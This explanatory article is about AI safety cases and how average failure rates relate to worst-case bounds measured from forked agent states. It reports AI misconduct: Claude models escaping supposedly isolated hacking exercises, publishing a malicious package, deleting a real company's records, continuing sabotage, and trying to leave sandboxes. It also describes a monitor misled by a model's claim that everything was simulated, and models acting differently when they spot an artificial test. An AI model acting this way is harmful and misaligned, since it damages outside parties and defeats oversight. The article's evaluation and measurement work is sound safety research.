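# Failure rates from adversarially chosen states: worst-case bounds and average rates in AI safety cases

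## Average failure rates and failure rates from chosen states

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands, move money or send messages until it finishes its task or gives up. Its failure rate is the share of its runs that end in some specified harm, such as a deleted database or a payment made twice. Developers cite failure rates when they argue that an agent is safe enough to release, and they measure them in two ways. They can count failures while the agent works on ordinary tasks, or they can put it into situations where failure looks likely and count failures there. The second method finds far more failures per run, but it measures the failure rate only in those situations. Mistaking one rate for the other can lead to an error of a factor of thousands in either direction.

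An episode is one run of an agent on one task, from start to finish. A state is everything that affects what happens next: the agent's full history so far and the condition of its environment, including the files, databases and accounts it can access. A state is reachable if it has a nonzero probability of occurring in deployment, and its reach probability is the probability that an episode enters it. The conditional failure rate of a state is the probability that an episode ends in failure, given that it is in that state. The average failure rate is the probability that an episode drawn from deployment ends in failure, so it weights states by how often they occur.

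Both kinds of rate can serve as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, and it later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the most capable AI systems. Its illustrative safety objective treats a risk as unacceptable if the system's chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in 10 million or more per year. Feakins and colleagues criticize AI developers for building safety cases too late, from tests run just before release. An aircraft engine counts as safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument. Even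 a well-measured failure rate is likewise only one part of the safety case for an AI system.

### Why testers choose the starting state

Ordinary runs almost never show a rare failure. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a tester should expect to see a failure with probability µ about once in 1/µ runs. They add that a one-in-a-billion failure still matters when a billion people run agents.

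In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took a uniform sample of past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Because the sample was representative, the share of bad replies was a direct estimate of the average failure rate. Across 60 comparisons, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale with the rates later seen in production. But if a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of producing it even once.

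Testers therefore start runs from states where failure is more likely. One source of these states is the near miss, an observed episode that almost ended in failure. For example, an agent might type a command that would wipe a production database, then decide not to run it. A tester can fork that episode by restoring the saved state from just before the decision and running the agent from there, usually many times. If the agent runs the command in 10 of 200 forks, the conditional failure rate at that point is about 5%.

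Restoring a state takes some work because most logs record the agent's commands but not the state of the machine it worked on. *MiRL* (2026) describes a training method that starts runs from points where an agent has already misbehaved, since waiting for the same misbehaviour to recur from step zero would take too much compute. To restore each point, the method reruns the logged commands one by one on a fresh machine, and keeps the starting point only if every command returns exactly the output in the log.

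*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) built its whole test set from chosen states. The researchers collected 4,568 episodes in which ten models attempted everyday tool-use tasks, searched them for the agents' own mistakes, and saved 129 states from immediately after a mistake, each with the environment and the history that the agent could see. Twelve models then resumed from these same states. Without help, the best model completed 16% of its recoveries. This rate applies to runs that began with an error already in place, and the researchers state that their dataset does not describe how often agents make errors.

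Because an agent rarely completes a long task such as setting up its own infrastructure, testers of dangerous capabilities divide the task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to multilevel splitting, a technique from the 1950s that estimates the probability of a rare event as a product of larger conditional probabilities. The paper also notes that results from prepared states apply to deployment only if the agent is no more likely to succeed from the states it reaches by itself, and that the tests do not check this.

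The two rates can differ widely. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four of Anthropic's Claude models for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. None of the models sabotaged research tasks that they started afresh. The testers then had a separate model write transcripts in which sabotage was already under way, cut them at various points, and let the Claude models continue. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and a preview of Opus 4.7 in none. UK AISI calls the evidence from these transcripts less direct, because the models may never meet such contexts in the real world.

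Real incidents show the same thing on a larger scale. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises that should have had no internet connection. Its researchers placed Claude Mythos 5 in a simulated replica of such an exercise, and the model did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. They also returned to the moment at which another model had recognised a real company and called off its attack. Run onward from there for up to ten actions, the model backed off only 5.5% of the time. (These were forks with an imitation environment: the researchers restored the transcript, and a Claude model made up the replies of the outside systems.)

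Compared with those percentages, the incidents themselves were very rare. A search of about 481 million transcripts found only the four, which comprised seven runs, or roughly 1.5 runs per 100 million transcripts. But most of those transcripts had little to do with hacking exercises. An earlier search of some 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access found three of the incidents, comprising six runs. That is about 43 per million, nearly 3,000 times the rate in the larger search. Neither figure is a deployment rate, because the exercises ran without the safeguards that protect released models. Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions behind the 82% arise in deployment, and that its automated tester was actively trying to bring out bad behaviour.

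Failure rates can also depend on the test settings evaluators choose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%) when UK AISI tested it with internet access deliberately switched on and the safeguards off. Those runs started from the beginning rather than from a chosen state, but the 21% rate applies only under those settings.

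### How the two rates fit together

One formula connects them. Pick a single checkpoint in every episode, for instance the moment just before the agent's twentieth action, and sort all episodes by the state they are in at that moment. Episodes that have already ended go into classes of their own, with a conditional failure rate of one if they ended in failure and zero if they did not. Write *r*(*s*) for the reach probability of state *s* at the checkpoint and *c*(*s*) for its conditional failure rate. Then

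$$\text{average failure rate} = \sum_s r(s)\,c(s), \qquad \text{where } \sum_s r(s) = 1.$$

Every episode that fails was in exactly one state at the checkpoint, and *r*(*s*)*c*(*s*) is the share of all episodes that were in *s* and went on to fail, so adding up the shares counts each failure once. Yang and colleagues write the same relation for a model's text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of an eventual failure, given the text so far, is the sum over possible next tokens of each token's probability times the probability of failure after it. Nobody can compute this sum over all possible continuations, because even GPT-2 Small, tiny by present standards, has about 10<sup>47</sup> possible outputs of ten tokens.

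The formula works only if the states are mutually exclusive and together cover every episode. If a tester lists "holds a stray password at action 20" and "holds a stray password at action 40" as separate entries in one sum, an episode that fits both counts twice, making the total too high. If the tester leaves out a state, the total excludes any failures that pass through it.

There are too many individual states to list, so testers group them into classes. A class's conditional failure rate is an average over its states, weighted by how often each occurs in deployment. A class with a rate of 5% might consist of states that all fail 5% of the time, or it might contain one dangerous state that accounts for a twelfth of the visits and fails 60% of the time, while the other states never fail. In the second case, a tester who forks only from the most alarming transcripts in the class would report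 a rate near 60%.

### A worked example

Suppose that one episode in 10,000 enters a risky class of states, such as those in which the agent has found a password it was not meant to have, and that 5% of these episodes end in failure. Among all other episodes, one in 10 million fails.

| State at the checkpoint | Reach probability | Conditional failure rate | Failures per million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
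| Risky class | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 5 |
| All other states | 9,999 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | about 0.1 |
| All episodes | 1 | | about 5.1 |

The average failure rate is about 5.1 per million episodes, or one failure in about 196,000. About 98% of failures come from the risky class, which is why a tester would want to start runs there. Runs forked from that class fail about once in 20, whereas a tester who ran 100,000 ordinary episodes would have a 60% chance of seeing no failures.

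Someone who read the 5% as an average would predict 50,000 failures in a million episodes, about 10,000 times too many. More forks would not correct the mistake, because they only make the estimate of the 5% more precise. The forks would look the same whether one episode in 1,000 entered the class or one in a million did, but the average would be about 50 failures per million episodes in the first case and about 0.15 in the second.

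Failure rates from selected cases can fail to show whether misbehaviour is becoming more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their representative sample with prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had led earlier models to behave badly. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency in production changed by at least half between releases, the selected prompts gave the right direction of change 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the representative sample did so 92% of the time.

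The opposite error, which is just as easy to make, is to apply the average rate to someone who can put the agent into the risky state at will. An average of five in a million describes the mix of episodes that produced it. An attacker who can plant a password where the agent will find it causes a failure in one attempt out of 20, and perhaps more often by aiming for the worst state in the class. If the attempts are independent, 14 of them give a better than even chance of at least one failure.

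The mix of states can change without an attacker. Some products switch models in the middle of a task to save money, and the new model inherits whatever the old one did. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports tests of such handovers after a weaker model had cheated or written a false record. Leading models passed 81% of the tasks, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. If a company began to switch models more often, it would raise the reach probability of those states, and therefore the average failure rate, even though no model had changed. In the worked example, a product change that sent one episode in 100 into the risky class would raise the average from about five failures in a million to about 500.

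An objective stated as a probability per year, like the one Buhl and colleagues sketch, concerns deployment as a whole, so the average failure rate and the number of episodes bear on it directly. But the average depends on reach probabilities, which are hard to measure and liable to change. A safety case doesn't need those probabilities if it bounds the conditional rate in every reachable state. That bound covers an attacker who chooses the state, and it also holds for the average, since an average cannot exceed the largest rate that goes into it. But the bound can be loose. If 5% is the highest conditional rate in the example, then 5% is a sound upper bound on the average whatever the reach probabilities are, but it is about 10,000 times the true average.

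## Deciding whether a safety case needs an average rate or a worst-case bound

A worst-state bound is an upper bound on the conditional failure rate that holds in every state of a specified set. As the worked example showed, this bound can be thousands of times higher than the average failure rate. The safety case's developer therefore needs a reason to accept such a loose bound or to add the safeguards that would lower it. A general wish to be cautious is not enough, because people assume the worst for different reasons, and some of those reasons support using an average.

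Buck Shlegeris argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that the field often conflates different reasons for worst-case thinking, and admits that he had mixed up two of them himself when thinking about training. A misaligned model may search for ways past its overseers, so removing only some of its strategies achieves little. The training process, by contrast, isn't aimed at producing a dangerous model. If a few of the many models that training could produce are dangerous, the risk depends on how common they are.

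### Someone chooses the state

If an opponent picks the state, it doesn't matter how often that state usually occurs. Shlegeris describes a reply to critics who call a bad action far-fetched, which is that the action would be a strange one to pick at random, but something powerful is selecting for actions like it. The critic then has to show that nobody is selecting, that bad options don't exist, or that they are too hard for the opponent to find.

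A worst-case bound can cover fewer states when an attacker controls only part of the agent's state. For example, a customer who uploads a file can plant a password in it but usually cannot rewrite the agent's earlier reasoning or change its permissions. The bound then needs to hold for every file the customer could upload, while the parts of the state that the customer cannot influence may still follow their ordinary distribution, provided the customer cannot see those parts and delay the upload until they favor an attack.

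The opponent may also be the model itself. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists strong control measures as one of four kinds of safety argument. People making this kind of argument generally assume that the model is trying to cause the failure, then assess the remaining risk.

A high failure rate doesn't imply that an adversary is choosing the states. Shlegeris distinguishes adversarial selection from a random draw from a mostly bad pool. If half of the models that training might find were safe, and nothing favoured the unsafe ones, the chance of getting a safe one would be 50%. The same reasoning applies to a class of states in which most forks fail. Disagreements about such a class are about a distribution, so people can settle them by measuring.

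### The mix of states is unknown or will change

Cryptographers design for an eavesdropper who reads every message, even though most messages have none. Shlegeris explains that they do this because a method that works under that assumption also works in every milder situation. A worst-state bound is appealing for the same reason. In the earlier example, a product change that sent 100 times as many episodes into the risky class raised the average failure rate about a hundredfold but did not change the 5% bound.

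A worst-case bound protects only against changes in how often states occur. A new model has new conditional failure rates, and a new tool can create states that the original set left out, so the developer has to establish the bound again after either change.

In the discussion that followed Shlegeris's post, one researcher raised a more basic objection, arguing that most worst-case assumptions make a problem entirely impossible. The researcher expected that no technique then available could make a language model fully robust to adversaries. Another participant pointed out that any solution acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, but this doesn't help if no such solution exists. This problem arises quickly with agents. If the set includes a state in which a disk is already failing and the data will be lost whatever the agent does, the conditional failure rate in that state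 is 100%, so the only valid bound for the whole set is also 100%.

One remedy is to count only the harm the agent adds compared with the best action available in that state. Decision theorists call this difference regret, and it can be small even when the outcome is terrible. Another remedy is to assume the worst about one feature of the situation, such as the contents of incoming files, and rely on data for the rest.

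A safety case can also apply the worst-case standard to fewer kinds of failure. An agent that corrupts a spreadsheet because it has never seen the format has failed through incompetence, and nobody can rule that out in every state. Some alignment researchers hope to rule out only failures in which a model competently pursues a goal its developers never intended. They argue that training makes a model competent only at things it practises, so the mechanism behind such a failure should be active, and perhaps visible, during training. But the boundary between the two kinds of failure is blurred, because an agent that slightly misjudges its user's wishes and then pursues its guess very capably could belong to either. Testers also have no sure way to know when they have found every failure. For example, if the first takes two seconds to find and each later one takes twice as long as the one before,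 the thirtieth takes 34 years.

### One failure is irreversible

An average can take account of the severity of irreversible harm, because an analyst can assign an enormous loss to an irreversible failure and multiply it by a small probability. Irreversibility is therefore not quite a sufficient reason for a worst-case standard, though it is often offered as one.

When nobody can learn from the first failure, what matters is the chance of even one failure over the system's whole life. At the earlier example's average of 5.1 failures per million episodes, the chance of at least one failure in a million independent episodes is about 99.4%. To keep that chance below 1%, the average would have to be below about one failure per 100 million episodes. Showing this with ordinary runs, at 95% confidence, would take about 300 million runs without a failure.

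So the average is still the right quantity here, but direct measurement cannot establish it. A worst-state bound is attractive when it is easier to prove, for example because the agent lacks the permissions to take the irreversible action.

### Copies of the model fail together

A company may run thousands of copies of one model. Suppose an agent's failure rate on some class of web pages averages 5%. That could mean that every page in the class misleads it 5% of the time, or that one page in 20 misleads it every time and the rest never do. If 1,000 copies all read the same page, they produce about 50 failures in the first case and either none or 1,000 in the second. The expected number is 50 in both cases, so the average rate doesn't show which case applies.

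The difference matters when harm grows faster than the number of failures, or when safety depends on copies checking one another. For example, three copies might vote on whether an action is safe, each wrong 5% of the time. The majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time if their errors are independent, and 5% of the time if they always err together. In the worst case it is wrong 7.5% of the time, because each wrong majority requires at least two individual errors and the three copies make 0.15 errors per vote on average. This bound uses a worst-case assumption only for how the errors coincide, which is the one thing nobody has measured. The individual error rates are still averages.

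### Reasons that concern effort

Shlegeris lists further reasons for focusing on bad scenarios. Researchers may think their work matters most in worlds that turn out worse than they expect. They may also want to prevent many kinds of disaster that are each unlikely, or to correct for the optimism of most plans. Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with the distinction between believing that things will go badly and choosing to work on the cases in which they do.

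A safety case makes a claim about risk, so a reason for choosing what to work on doesn't justify a worst-state bound. An average can include unlikely routes to failure. If there are 100 such routes, each with a probability of one in 1,000, their combined probability is at most 10%, which may well deserve attention without any worst-case assumption. Optimism about the risk is likewise a reason to revise the estimate upwards.

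### What averages are for

Comparing two models requires an average over the same mix of states, because models differ in which states they handle badly. In simulated tests that Anthropic ran in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 took a severely harmful action in 21% of hacking exercises and Claude Opus 5 in 31%. When the task could not be completed inside the sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain the agent), Opus 4.6 tried to get out in 56% of runs and Opus 5 in 15%. Anthropic warns against using these tests to rank models precisely. Even if the rates were exact, which model is safer would depend on how often each situation arises in deployment.

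Average rates also help a team decide which failures to fix first. Suppose agents fail 60% of the time in a state they enter once in a billion episodes, and 0.1% of the time in a state they enter once in 100 episodes. The rare state accounts for 0.0006 failures per million episodes and the common one for 10. A team that ranked states by conditional failure rate would fix the rare state first, even though fixing the common one would prevent far more failures.

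An operations team staffing an incident desk needs to know how many incidents to expect. At an average rate of 5.1 failures per million episodes, 20 million episodes a month would produce about 100 incidents, whereas the 5% worst-state bound would allow up to a million. OpenAI's deployment simulation, described above, produces such forecasts, and nuclear precursor analysis makes related estimates from near misses at working plants.

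Deciding whether a safeguard is worth using requires weighing the burden it imposes in every episode against the harm it prevents in a few. Decision theory offers several ways to do this, depending on how much the decision-maker knows about how often each state occurs.

### Three decision rules

Let *L*(*a*, *s*) be the average loss if the company chooses option *a* and an episode is in state *s*, and let *r*(*s*) be the reach probability, as before. A company that knows *r* can minimise the expected loss:

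$$\min_a \sum_s r(s)\,L(a,s).$$

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule in the 1940s for choosing without any probabilities over states. It selects the option whose worst case is least bad:

$$\min_a \max_s L(a,s).$$

The usual name is maximin, because the textbook version maximises the minimum utility, which amounts to minimising the maximum loss. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a foundation to a rule in between, called maxmin expected utility. The decision-maker has a set *C* of probability distributions that all seem possible, computes each option's expected loss under the least favourable one, and picks the option for which that figure is smallest:

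$$\min_a \max_{r \in C} \sum_s r(s)\,L(a,s).$$

If *C* contains a single distribution, this is ordinary expected loss. If *C* contains every distribution, it is Wald's rule, because the least favourable distribution puts all its weight on the worst state.

The rules can recommend three different actions on the same facts. In the earlier example, the agent fails in 5% of episodes in the risky class and in one in 10 million other episodes. Suppose a failure costs a million dollars and the agent's work is worth 100 dollars an episode. A human reviewer would cost 10 dollars an episode and cut the risky class's failure rate to 0.5%. The company's best guess is that one episode in 10,000 enters the class, but it might be anything from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000.

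| Option | Expected loss at the best guess (dollars per episode) | Highest expected loss in the range | Loss in the worst state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without a reviewer | **5.10** | 50.10 | 50,000 |
| Release with a reviewer | 10.60 | **15.10** | 5,010 |
| Do not release | 100 | 100 | **100** |

The lowest figure in each column is in bold. Releasing the agent without a reviewer is best by expected loss, releasing it with a reviewer is best by maxmin expected utility, and keeping it off the market is best by Wald's rule.

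Wald's answer looks excessive here, since it would be the same if the risky class turned up once in a trillion episodes. His rule makes more sense when an attacker can put the agent into that class at will. The middle rule depends heavily on who draws up *C* and how. A range that is too narrow gives the same false confidence as a single guess, and one that is too wide gives the same answer as Wald's rule. But the company may not need to know the reach probability precisely. The reviewer is worth the money if more than about one episode in 4,500 enters the risky class, and withholding the agent is better still only above about one in 56. Evidence that the reach probability lies between those two figures would therefore be enough to choose the reviewer.

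### How aviation and nuclear regulators combine the two

The US Federal Aviation Administration applies both kinds of standard to large aircraft. Its rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) requires that a catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the rule, puts "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion or less per flight hour. Engineers calculate this average by dividing the number of times they predict the condition will occur over the life of all aircraft of the type by those aircraft's total flying hours. Under the ban on catastrophic single failures, however, designers must assume that any one component will fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability". The exceptions are narrow,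 such as a failure so physically implausible that the FAA agrees it will never happen. Failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. By that standard, three copies of a model that vote on an action are a single component until someone shows that their errors are independent.

The ban guards against mistaken probability estimates. A designer who wrongly calculates that a valve will fail once in a trillion hours must still build an aircraft that survives the valve's failure. The ban is not a defence against attackers, since the FAA leaves sabotage out of the external events it asks designers to consider.

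Some failures stay hidden for many flights, and a fleet-wide average can conceal the danger to an aircraft that already has one. For catastrophes that need two failures, one of which could stay hidden, the FAA therefore limits each part of the calculation as well as the overall probability. The total probability of the hidden failures may not exceed one in 1,000. With a hidden failure present, the remaining chance of catastrophe must be "remote", or about one in 100,000 or less per flight hour. The product of these two limits is one in 100 million per flight hour, which is ten times the overall limit, so the manufacturer has to do better on at least one of them.

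In a safety case for an AI agent, the probability of the hidden failure corresponds to a reach probability, and the chance of catastrophe given that failure corresponds to a conditional failure rate. The FAA also permits the equivalent of a worst-state bound. A manufacturer normally has to eliminate dangerous hidden failures or keep them short-lived, but is exempt if the system meets the probability targets on the assumption that the hidden failure has already happened, which means setting the reach probability to 1.

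Nuclear regulation began with lists of accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines a *design-basis accident* as a postulated accident that a plant must withstand without losing the systems needed to protect the public. In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts instead trace many possible sequences of failures and estimate how often each would occur and how much harm it would do.

The balance has recently moved towards probabilities. According to the law firm K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the NRC affirmed Part 53, a new, voluntary licensing route, on 25 March 2026. The NRC gives probabilistic risk assessment a prominent role in Part 53, which the American Action Forum, a think tank, describes as a departure from the older requirement that a reactor's safety functions survive any single component failure. Part 53 still has requirements for design-basis accidents, which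 Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) lists among the new safety criteria. It also retains defence in depth, the use of successive protective measures, which the NRC has described as a way to apply deterministic principles where there is uncertainty.

Aviation and nuclear power both keep some requirements that don't depend on probability estimates, but neither requires a design to survive every conceivable state. Aviation assumes one failure at a time and uses probabilities for combinations of failures, while a nuclear plant has to withstand a stated list of accidents. A worst-state bound for an AI agent also covers only a stated set of states, and that set can leave out a state from which the agent is more likely to fail.

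### A state that the test design ruled out

That happened in the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. One outside partner had built all the exercises. Each gave a Claude model a fictional target and a secret to retrieve from it. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access but didn't specify which systems it was allowed to attack. A misconfiguration had left the internet reachable.

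Claude Mythos 5 found credentials inside its exercise and used them to get online by its thirtieth action. It later published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had a similar name, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It did this to the same company in four runs, as one would expect from copies with the same flaw in the same situation.

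The incidents were hard to find. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three on 30 July, after the smaller of the two searches mentioned earlier. That search, which covered 141,006 runs according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), missed a group of transcripts that also had internet access. The fourth incident was found in that group in August. In the later search, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed.

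The test design assumed zero probability that the model would be connected to the real internet. A worst-state bound over the states that the design allowed would have missed the incidents, and so would an average over correctly isolated runs. A designer following the aviation rule would have assumed that the isolation fails, however unlikely that seemed, and asked what the model would do next. Anthropic had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added one to its pre-release tests.

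The same designer would also have asked whether the remaining safeguards were independent of the model's mistake. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. It flagged about half when that reasoning was removed. Under the FAA's definition, the model's error and the monitor's would count as a single failure.

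### Matching the claim to the quantity

| Claim in the safety case | Quantity it needs |
|---|---|
| An attacker succeeds in at most a stated share of attempts | Worst-state bound over the states that the attacker can bring about |
| The risk stays low even if the model is trying to cause the failure | Worst-state bound that holds whatever the model does |
| The risk stays low however customers' use changes | Worst-state bound over all reachable states or, if the change has known limits, the highest average failure rate within them |
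| No single safeguard's failure leads to catastrophe | Conditional failure rate with each safeguard assumed to have failed, one at a time |
| An irreversible failure is unlikely ever to happen | Upper bound on the average failure rate, combined with the total number of episodes |
| Several copies that check one another are safe | Each copy's error rate, with a measured or worst-case assumption about how often errors coincide |
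| One model is safer than another in a given product | Average failure rates of both over the same mix of states |
| A safeguard is worth its cost | Average failure rates with and without it, and the cost of a failure |
| One class of states should be fixed before another | Reach probability times conditional failure rate for each class |
| A stated number of incidents will occur next year | Average failure rate times the expected number of episodes |

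## When a bound on conditional failure rates needs no reach probabilities

Some failures can happen only after the agent reaches a recognisable kind of state. For example, an agent that starts without the password to a production database cannot delete the database until it finds the password. An entry set is a set of states that every failing episode must enter before it fails. In this example, the states in which the agent has just found the password form an entry set. If the conditional failure rate is at most 5% in every state of an entry set, the average failure rate is also at most 5%, however many episodes enter the set.

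### The inequality and its proof

Call the entry set *C* and consider a single episode. It may enter *C* several times, but it has at most one first entry. Write *h*(*s*) for the probability that *s* is the first state in *C* that the episode enters, and *H* for the sum of these probabilities, which is the probability of entering *C* at all. As before, *c*(*s*) is the conditional failure rate. Then

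$$\text{average failure rate} = \sum_{s \in C} h(s)\,c(s) = H\,\bar{c} \le \max_{s \in C} c(s),$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the mean conditional rate at first entry, with each state weighted by how often episodes first enter *C* there.

The proof sorts failing episodes by the state in which they first entered *C*, much as the earlier formula sorted episodes by their state at a checkpoint. The share of all episodes that first enter at *s* and go on to fail is *h*(*s*)*c*(*s*), because a state includes everything that affects what happens next, so the route to *s* makes no further difference to the failure rate. Adding these shares gives the sum, and dividing and multiplying by *H* turns it into *H* times a weighted mean of the *c*(*s*). That mean cannot exceed the largest *c*(*s*), and *H* cannot exceed one. The reach probabilities drop out at this last step, when the proof replaces *H* with one.

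The simplest entry set is the set of states in which episodes begin. Yang and colleagues note that the probability of eventual failure before a model writes its first token is the overall failure rate. Bacci and Parker (2020) use starting states this way in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for neural networks that balance a pole or a cart. They take the highest failure probability over a set of starting states and offer it as a guarantee for every run that begins in the set.

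In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) derive the same bound starting from the average error rate. One of their systems steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. They write its probability of error as *x*·*b*, where *x* lists the probability of each starting state and *b* lists the probability of error from each. A linear program then finds the largest *x*·*b* among the distributions that an expert considers possible, which is the same maximisation as in maxmin expected utility. If the expert rules out nothing, the result is the worst-state bound, and any limit on *x* can only lower it.

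The bound exceeds the average by a factor of 1/*H*, multiplied by the ratio of the worst conditional rate to the mean one. In the running example, one episode in 10,000 enters the risky class. If every state in that class fails 5% of the time, the whole gap comes from 1/*H*. If instead one state fails 60% of the time and the others never fail, but the mean is still 5%, the gap is 12 times larger.

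### Failures that bypass the entry set

The proof uses the fact that every failing episode enters *C*. If some failures bypass it, their probability has to go on top:

$$\text{average failure rate} \le \max_{s \in C} c(s) + \Pr(\text{failure without entering } C).$$

The running example needs this correction because episodes that never enter the risky class still fail about once in 10 million, so the bound is 5% plus 0.1 per million. The example states this extra term, but in practice a developer has to bound it. The term is itself a small average failure rate, and forks from *C* provide no information about it, so the developer needs ordinary runs or, better, a barrier such as a database that refuses every deletion without the password.

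A striking test result may lead a developer to choose an entry set that is too small. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how an unsafe plan spreads from one agent to another. They had a modified model write the beginnings of harmful episodes in 20 scenarios, presented each to another agent as work in progress, and told it to continue. The agents carried out harmful actions in 40–95% of these runs, depending on the model, compared with 0–5% when they did normal tasks in the same scenarios.

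Defining *C* from those figures as the states in which an agent has inherited an unsafe plan would leave out agents that think of the harmful shortcut themselves, a case Wu and colleagues distinguish from adopting such a plan. The low rate on normal tasks does not show that this case is rare, because an agent that did no harm in 20 independent normal runs could still have a true rate as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Wu and colleagues say that their baseline is too small to measure very rare deviations.

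They also looked for unplanned connections between agents that were supposed to work separately. In the default setup of mini-SWE-agent, a widely available coding agent, two containers (isolated environments for running software) shared a network, and one could read fresh data from the other. The bound still holds if such a connection provides an unexpected way into *C*, because it already allows for every episode entering *C*, but it fails if the connection provides a way around *C*. If a developer had defined *C* as "has received a message through the official channel", the shared network would be a way around it.

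The same correction applies to states in *C* that the bound does not cover. The developer can treat these states as a separate set and add the probability of reaching it, but the argument was meant to avoid reach probabilities.

### What a fork has to measure

In the proof, *c*(*s*) is the probability of failure at any later time in the episode, including after the agent has apparently recovered, left the dangerous situation and come back to it. A test that stops early measures a smaller probability. If an agent had a 1% chance of failing at each action, forks of ten actions would show a failure rate of about 10%, while an episode with 100 actions left would fail 63% of the time. Anthropic's forks, described earlier, ran for up to ten actions, so they give a failure rate for those actions only. Bacci and Parker computed their guarantees for at most seven time steps, and state that horizon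 as part of the guarantee.

A measured failure rate can depend heavily on whether unfinished runs count as failures. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, forked coding agents from many points in failed attempts to fix real software bugs. They define the value of a history as the probability that the agent succeeds from that point within its remaining budget of steps. Of 15,576 forks of their main agent, 31% used up the budget, and all of those counted as failures because the bug was still there. A safety test, by contrast, usually counts a fork as safe if it runs out of steps before the agent does any harm, although in deployment the agent might have carried on.

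The state also includes the agent's remaining budget. When Shen and colleagues gave ten trajectories of a weaker agent the full budget at every fork, the largest loss of value moved to a later step in all ten, so part of what had looked like the effect of a bad decision was due to a shortage of time. If a developer tests an agent with 50 steps remaining but deploys it with 500, the test measures the wrong conditional rate, and for harmful actions it probably makes the agent look safer than it is.

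The agent must also behave in the test as it would in deployment, which is doubtful when someone else has written its history. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, had models continue transcripts that showed them misbehaving, then asked whether the earlier messages were their own. Claude Opus 4.5 said that 88% of them were not. That test had no control group, because the researchers could not easily get the model to misbehave in this way itself. In a separate, controlled test on harmless preferences, the same model detected 9% to 35% of inserted text that contradicted its views and never disowned its own text.

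Suppose an agent's true conditional failure rate is 5%, but it recognises 88% of forks as artificial and behaves perfectly whenever it does. The failure rate measured on the forks would then be 0.6%. This example is close to the worst case, since Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation across models between detecting an insertion and resisting it. The clues can also be trivial, such as the hidden formatting tags that their testing software had added to some restored messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason for disowning the messages, and its answers changed substantially once the researchers removed the tags.

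Forking an agent's own episodes avoids most of this. Shen and colleagues give the agent back its recorded messages with nothing added and keep every setting fixed. They replay the logged commands much as *MiRL* does, but also check that the changed files match the record. They also fork before the agent has done anything and compare the results with ordinary runs. The forked and ordinary runs agreed on all five trajectories they checked, although samples this small would reveal only a large difference.

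About a quarter of the trajectories failed the replay check, mostly because their commands printed values that change from run to run, and the researchers discarded them. That is reasonable in a study of where agents go wrong, but it would leave a safety case's bound incomplete, because the discarded trajectories contain states that deployment can reach and that no fork has tested.

### Labels that cover many histories

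Testers usually define the classes of states in *C* by labels, such as "has found a password" or "has just made an error", and fork from a sample of histories that fit each label. The resulting failure rate is an average over the class, so it does not bound the rate from the worst state in it.

In the ordinary runs in Shen and colleagues' study, the main agent attempted 150 bug-fixing tasks eight times each and failed in 32% of runs. It succeeded in all eight attempts at 77 of the tasks and failed all eight at 28 others, which account for more than half of the failures. If the label were "is starting a bug-fixing task", the measured failure rate would be 32%, although the rate for many individual tasks was close to zero or one.

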